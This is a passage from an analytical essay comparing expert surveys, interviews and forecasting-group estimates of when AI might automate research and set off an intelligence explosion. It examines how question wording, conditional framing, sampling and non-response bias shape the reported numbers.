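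The answers also depended heavily on who replied. Of the 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, a field that attracts people who think it can be built. They gave a median of 90% for 30 years. Müller and Bostrom also wrote to the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and the 29 who replied gave medians of 50% for 30 years and 5% for 2 years. As Thorstad notes, the most-cited group wasn't sceptical about human-level AI itself. They gave it a 50% chance by 2050 and 90% by 2070.

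### The same argument in 2016, 2022 and 2023

In 2016, Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts and her colleagues asked about the feedback loop directly. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. Some of them read an argument that began by supposing that AI systems do nearly all research and development. Better AI would then speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. Respondents judged how likely it was that the argument was "broadly correct":

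| Answer | Probability it stood for | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 12% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 17% |
| About even | 41–60% | 21% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 26% |

Half of the respondents thought the argument was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. But those who answered "unlikely" could have meant a 40% chance that it was right. If we take the midpoint of each answer's range, the average probability is about 43%, which is high for a claim about which the 2009 Asilomar panel expressed "overall skepticism".

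The question was about what would happen after AI took over research, so a respondent who thought that would take 200 years could still answer "quite likely". The argument is also about technology in general, which is harder to speed up tenfold than AI research, since new drugs still need clinical trials and new power stations still have to be built.

AI Impacts asked the question again in its next two surveys. In 2022, when 738 researchers replied, 54% thought the argument had at least an about even chance of being correct, up from 50% in 2016. In October 2023, when 2,778 replied, the share was again just over half.

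Opinion on this question therefore hardly changed during the seven years in which language models went from a research topic to a product used by hundreds of millions of people. This is understandable, because better language models are a good reason to expect automated research sooner but much weaker evidence about what would happen once research was automated.

### Human-level AI keeps getting closer

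Respondents changed their minds much more about when machines would reach the human level. AI Impacts calls this "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the date by which each survey put the chance at 50%:

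| When researchers answered | Respondents | Response rate | Year in which the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580, after removing people invited by mistake | 10% | 2042 |

The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years. Portfolio's account of the fourth survey covers dates and risks but not the argument for an intelligence explosion.

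These years come from an average of the respondents' forecasts, so they do not mean that half of the respondents expected human-level AI by then. Each respondent gave three points on a curve, such as a 10% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Individuals disagreed widely, as AI Impacts pointed out when it published the 2023 results, and the average does not show this.

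*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 survey, reports that the averaged curve also gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027, less than about four years after the survey, even though the respondents as a group expected to wait more than two decades.

### Two wordings, 56 years apart

The wording of the question changes the forecasts in these surveys by decades. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when every *occupation* would be fully automatable. In the December 2024 survey, the forecast chance reached 50% in 2042 for tasks and in 2098 for occupations. The gap was larger in 2023, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

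These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people can presumably do every occupation too. Full automation of occupations should therefore come no later than human-level AI, but respondents expect it two generations later.

AI Impacts says it isn't clear why the gap is so large. Before answering, respondents who got the question about occupations considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. This may be part of the explanation, because someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may find it harder to imagine machines doing every job. The definitions also differ slightly, but not by enough to explain a 56-year gap.

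Whether a survey asks for a year or a probability has a smaller effect. "In what year will the chance reach 50%?" tends to produce earlier dates than "What is the chance within 20 years?", although a person with a settled view should give matching answers. Thorstad describes the 2016 survey as moderately sensitive to framing, but it seems more sensitive than that, given the gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations.

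AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that people underestimate how robust the surveys are, partly because earlier write-ups explained the methods too briefly. The group asked nearly the same questions each time, so a framing effect should distort each survey similarly, which makes the shift in the forecast date from 2061 to 2042 more trustworthy than either date. But the framing effects show that most respondents had no settled forecast and worked one out when asked.

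### Twenty-five interviews

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 (14%) who agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, and five were in the wider technology industry or at nonprofits.

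The interviewer first asked how AI might change AI research, then said that some thinkers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI quickly develops more advanced AI, "even faster and better than the last time", until the process sustains itself without human intervention. The interviewer asked, "Do you expect this dynamic? Are you skeptical of parts?"

Nearly everyone accepted that AI could improve itself in this way. Field and colleagues write in one place that all but one participant acknowledged the possibility, and in another that two clearly dismissed the premise. But 16 of the 25 were sceptical of explosive growth because of technical constraints. Eleven mentioned computing power as a limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part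 was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can already generate plenty of both.

The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics were more divided, and several thought conceptual breakthroughs were still missing. One doctoral student argued that experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise an important new idea in advance, so a model trained on ordinary ideas is unlikely to learn to do so.

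Participants explained the divide in ways unflattering to both sides. A company researcher said that people inside the companies had repeatedly seen objections to rapid progress turn out false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where someone who brings up an intelligence explosion risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Others said that believers leave universities to join AI companies, and that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

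So the divide may reflect better information, self-selection or incentives, and the interviews cannot show how much each contributes. The best evidence for better information is that METR's later results fit the company researchers' expectations better than the academics', though these results cover only the early part of the expected path. One company researcher suggested watching for AI systems that can complete 40-hour tasks, which were then perhaps five doublings away. By the spring of 2026, METR's time horizon had reached at least 16 hours. A nonprofit researcher said the most useful evidence would be a direct measurement of how much AI speeds up work inside a leading company, which METR attempted at Anthropic a year later.

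The sample is small and was not meant to be representative. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through workshops, and ten through personal connections and recommendations. People who have written about an idea are more likely to take it seriously, even when they criticise it. One author alone developed the categories for the transcripts, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. Nearly everyone interviewed accepted the possibility, but the interviews are best read as a collection of reasons, not as an estimate of how many AI researchers accept it.

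### Forecasters who keep score

Researchers who are expert at building AI are not necessarily good at forecasting it, and surveying more of them doesn't fix this. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific numerical predictions about AI and measures their accuracy over time, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. The experienced forecasters include "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on earlier questions, mostly about politics and economics.

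The institute asked its panel how likely AI progress was to become three times faster by 2029, so that three years of progress would take one. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Such a speed-up would be a large step towards an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, though it is debatable whether it would count as one.

Superforecasters usually start with how often similar events have happened. Few technologies have suddenly started to improve three times as fast, so 8% is a sensible estimate from that starting point. Experts know more about how AI research works, but they may also be more inclined to believe their field is important.

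Scoring can help to decide between them, but a single question is a poor test. A common method squares the distance between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better:

- If the acceleration does not happen, the expert scores 0.20² = 0.04 and the superforecaster 0.08² = 0.006.
- If it happens, the expert scores 0.80² = 0.64 and the superforecaster 0.92² = 0.85.

The superforecaster would do slightly better in one case and the expert somewhat better in the other, and either could have been lucky. The institute needs many questions to find out who forecasts better, and the answer could differ for questions about sudden changes, because few of those have ever been resolved.

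METR's assessment makes both medians look low. If Anthropic's pace has already doubled, a threefold pace by 2029 no longer seems remote. However, a threefold acceleration across the whole field would be a bigger change than one at a single company.

Portfolio reports that the institute's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of leading AI companies do, and that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts.

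### "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All"

The AI Futures Project has published the best-known forecasts of an intelligence explosion, and has revised them to both earlier and later dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI systems might automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. That was only the most likely single year, and the median forecasts were later, though many readers took the scenario as a prediction that it would happen in 2027. By publication, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

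The most likely year and the median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and 2030 8%, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted that full automation of coding would take about three to five years longer than its previous model had predicted, largely because the new model assumed smaller speed-ups from partly automated research. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the new forecast date for superintelligence was 2034.

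The dates moved earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), which changed Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. METR's time horizons had grown faster than they expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. He had thought that an Automated Coder would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take people three years, and he cut this to one year.

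That revision exposes a weakness in the method. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to automated coding, so forecasters who change their minds about the target change their forecast even if the trend stays the same. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted this in August and added that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be sufficient. They began to extrapolate how much faster AI makes software engineers. They measured how long the gain in speed takes to double, for example from 0.5 (1.5 times the normal speed) to 1 (twice the normal speed), and extended that trend. The new method hardly changed their forecasts.

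Less than three months later, they changed a lot. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November with the headline about 2027, responded mainly to METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimates of the overall speed-up and of AI's share in it to calculate that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

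They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" during 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They used several methods to reach the new date:

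| Method | When a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit that each ECI point brings to software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
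| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent. If Anthropic's recent progress came largely from one unusually large training run, as Ord suspects, several of these dates are too early for the same reason.

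The last method has another problem. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. If the reported speed-up is real, the rare fast runs may have been right, as Lifland and colleagues' filter assumes, or the model may be wrong in a way that also affects its later predictions. Lifland and colleagues took the second possibility seriously and listed possible faults, but reached no firm conclusion. The measurement may also be too high. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3, which would mean AI contributed a speed-up of only about 1.2.

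The headline also goes further than the forecasts. A Superhuman AI Researcher could automate AI research, but whether an intelligence explosion followed would depend on the returns to research and on bottlenecks such as computing power. Another of the group's methods, a simple model by Tom Davidson, predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if the software feedback loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

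thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He complained that many of these revisions "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months. This is a fair criticism of anyone who ignored those reports. But companies have an interest in appearing to accelerate, so waiting for an outside assessment was not foolish.

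When a group's forecast moves by years within months, its latest date is unlikely to be the final one. The forecasters do at least revise their dates in response to evidence, and they publish enough of their reasoning for others to see what changed.

### Why the numbers are so far apart

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears when the questions are set side by side:

| Who answered | What they judged | Answer |
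|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | Superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI | 75% (median) |
| AI authors in 2016 | An argument that technological progress could become ten times faster within five years, once AI does nearly all research | 29% called it likely or quite likely |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | A threefold acceleration by 2029 | 20% (median) |
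| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | The same | 8% (median) |
| AI Futures Project | A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | "Likely" |

One person could consistently give the first two answers, taking the 29% in the second as her own probability, and also accept either forecast for 2029. She would think that superintelligence will follow human-level AI within a few decades, that a tenfold speed-up is less likely than not, and that little of this will happen by 2029.

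Many of the questions are conditional, and leaving out the condition can make the answers misleading. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 60% chance of an intelligence explosion once AI does nearly all research, but only a 10% chance that AI will do so by 2030. Her chance of an explosion by 2030 is then at most 6%. A newspaper that reported only the 60% would badly mislead its readers. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, similarly asks how many months will pass between the first general AI and the first superintelligence. Someone who answers 12 months isn't predicting when the first general AI will arrive.

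The AI Futures Project's forecast rests on the political condition that there is no slowdown. Suppose Dana gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and thinks there is a one in three chance that a slowdown will delay it beyond that year. Her overall probability is then 40%. A slowdown is no longer a remote possibility. Less than three weeks after the forecast appeared, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks.

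Loose definitions can also make survey results misleading. In the first nine days of October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26.2% of them said that recursive self-improvement already exists, and another 21.4% expected it within two years. The survey's definition required only that a system help to create a better version of itself, which could continue the process with little human intervention. A loop that meets this definition could be far too weak to sustain an acceleration, so the 26.2% were not necessarily saying that a singularity had begun.

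Non-response can also bias a survey. Suppose AI Impacts invites 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 think an intelligence explosion is likely. If 15% of those 300 reply, but only 8% of the other 700 do, the survey gets 45 replies from believers and 56 from everyone else. The overall response rate is about 10%, as in the survey of December 2024, but believers make up about 45% of replies and only 30% of the researchers invited. Sandkühler and colleagues checked for such bias in 2023 and found that most groups replied at similar rates. This suggests that differences they could observe, such as career stage, caused little bias, but nobody can directly compare the opinions of people who reply with those of people who don't.

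The latest AI Impacts survey could also be biased the other way, towards later dates. It invited people who had published at six leading academic venues in 2023. According to its report, staff of leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies publish less than they used to. If Field and colleagues are right about the divide between companies and universities, more replies from company staff would have moved the dates earlier.

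Some opinions are also out of date by the time they are published. AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later. The respondents had not seen Claude Code, let alone systems that write most of a company's code. Many of them would probably give earlier dates now, as respondents did in each of the previous surveys. The AI Futures Project's November forecast has the opposite problem, because it relies heavily on a report that was only days old.

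Forecasters still disagree about how far the recent acceleration will continue. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would very probably make AI progress at least three times as fast by 2029, so a group that considers such a researcher likely cannot accept a chance as low as 8% for that speedup.

### Hardly anyone asks whether it is possible

Almost every question in these surveys is about likelihood or timing. The closest thing to a question about possibility is usually the option to answer "never". Müller and Bostrom describe a poll at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, where 41% of respondents said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In their own survey, about 4% said that the chance of human-level AI would never reach 50%. In the Cybernews survey, 3.9% chose a stronger statement, that artificial general intelligence cannot be achieved,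 and three of the 103 respondents said that AI would never improve itself recursively.

The people polled and the questions differed between these polls, so the fall from 41% to about 4% does not measure a change in opinion. But the recent answers suggest that very few AI researchers now think human-level AI is impossible. This fits the 2025 AAAI poll, in which most respondents doubted only that current approaches would produce it.

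"Never" is an ambiguous answer. One respondent may choose it because she accepts Penrose's argument about the brain, another because he expects funding to run out, and a third because she thinks governments will ban the research. Only the first means that ordinary computers cannot do what the question describes even in principle, and the third is predicting what governments will do rather than judging what is possible.

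In the question that AI Impacts repeated, respondents judged how likely an argument was to be correct. The argument was only that the feedback loop *could* make progress ten times faster, but some respondents may have read "could" as "would". A person who thinks an explosion is certainly possible but improbable might answer "quite likely" if they read it as "could" and "quite unlikely" if they read it as "would".

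Field and colleagues came closer to distinguishing logical, physical and practical obstacles, because they could hear people's reasons. Their participants argued mostly about computing power, data and research taste, which are practical obstacles, though a few saw physical limits on computing as a barrier to explosive growth. A questionnaire could separate these views by asking anyone who answers "never" whether the obstacle is a contradiction, a law of nature, a lack of means or a decision not to proceed.

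Researchers' opinions are not much help in deciding whether a singularity is logically possible. A theorem ruling out runaway self-improvement would hold however many researchers disagreed, and without such a theorem, majority opinion could not prove that such self-improvement is impossible. Researchers' opinions are much more useful on practical possibility, because they see every day which research tasks machines still fail to do.
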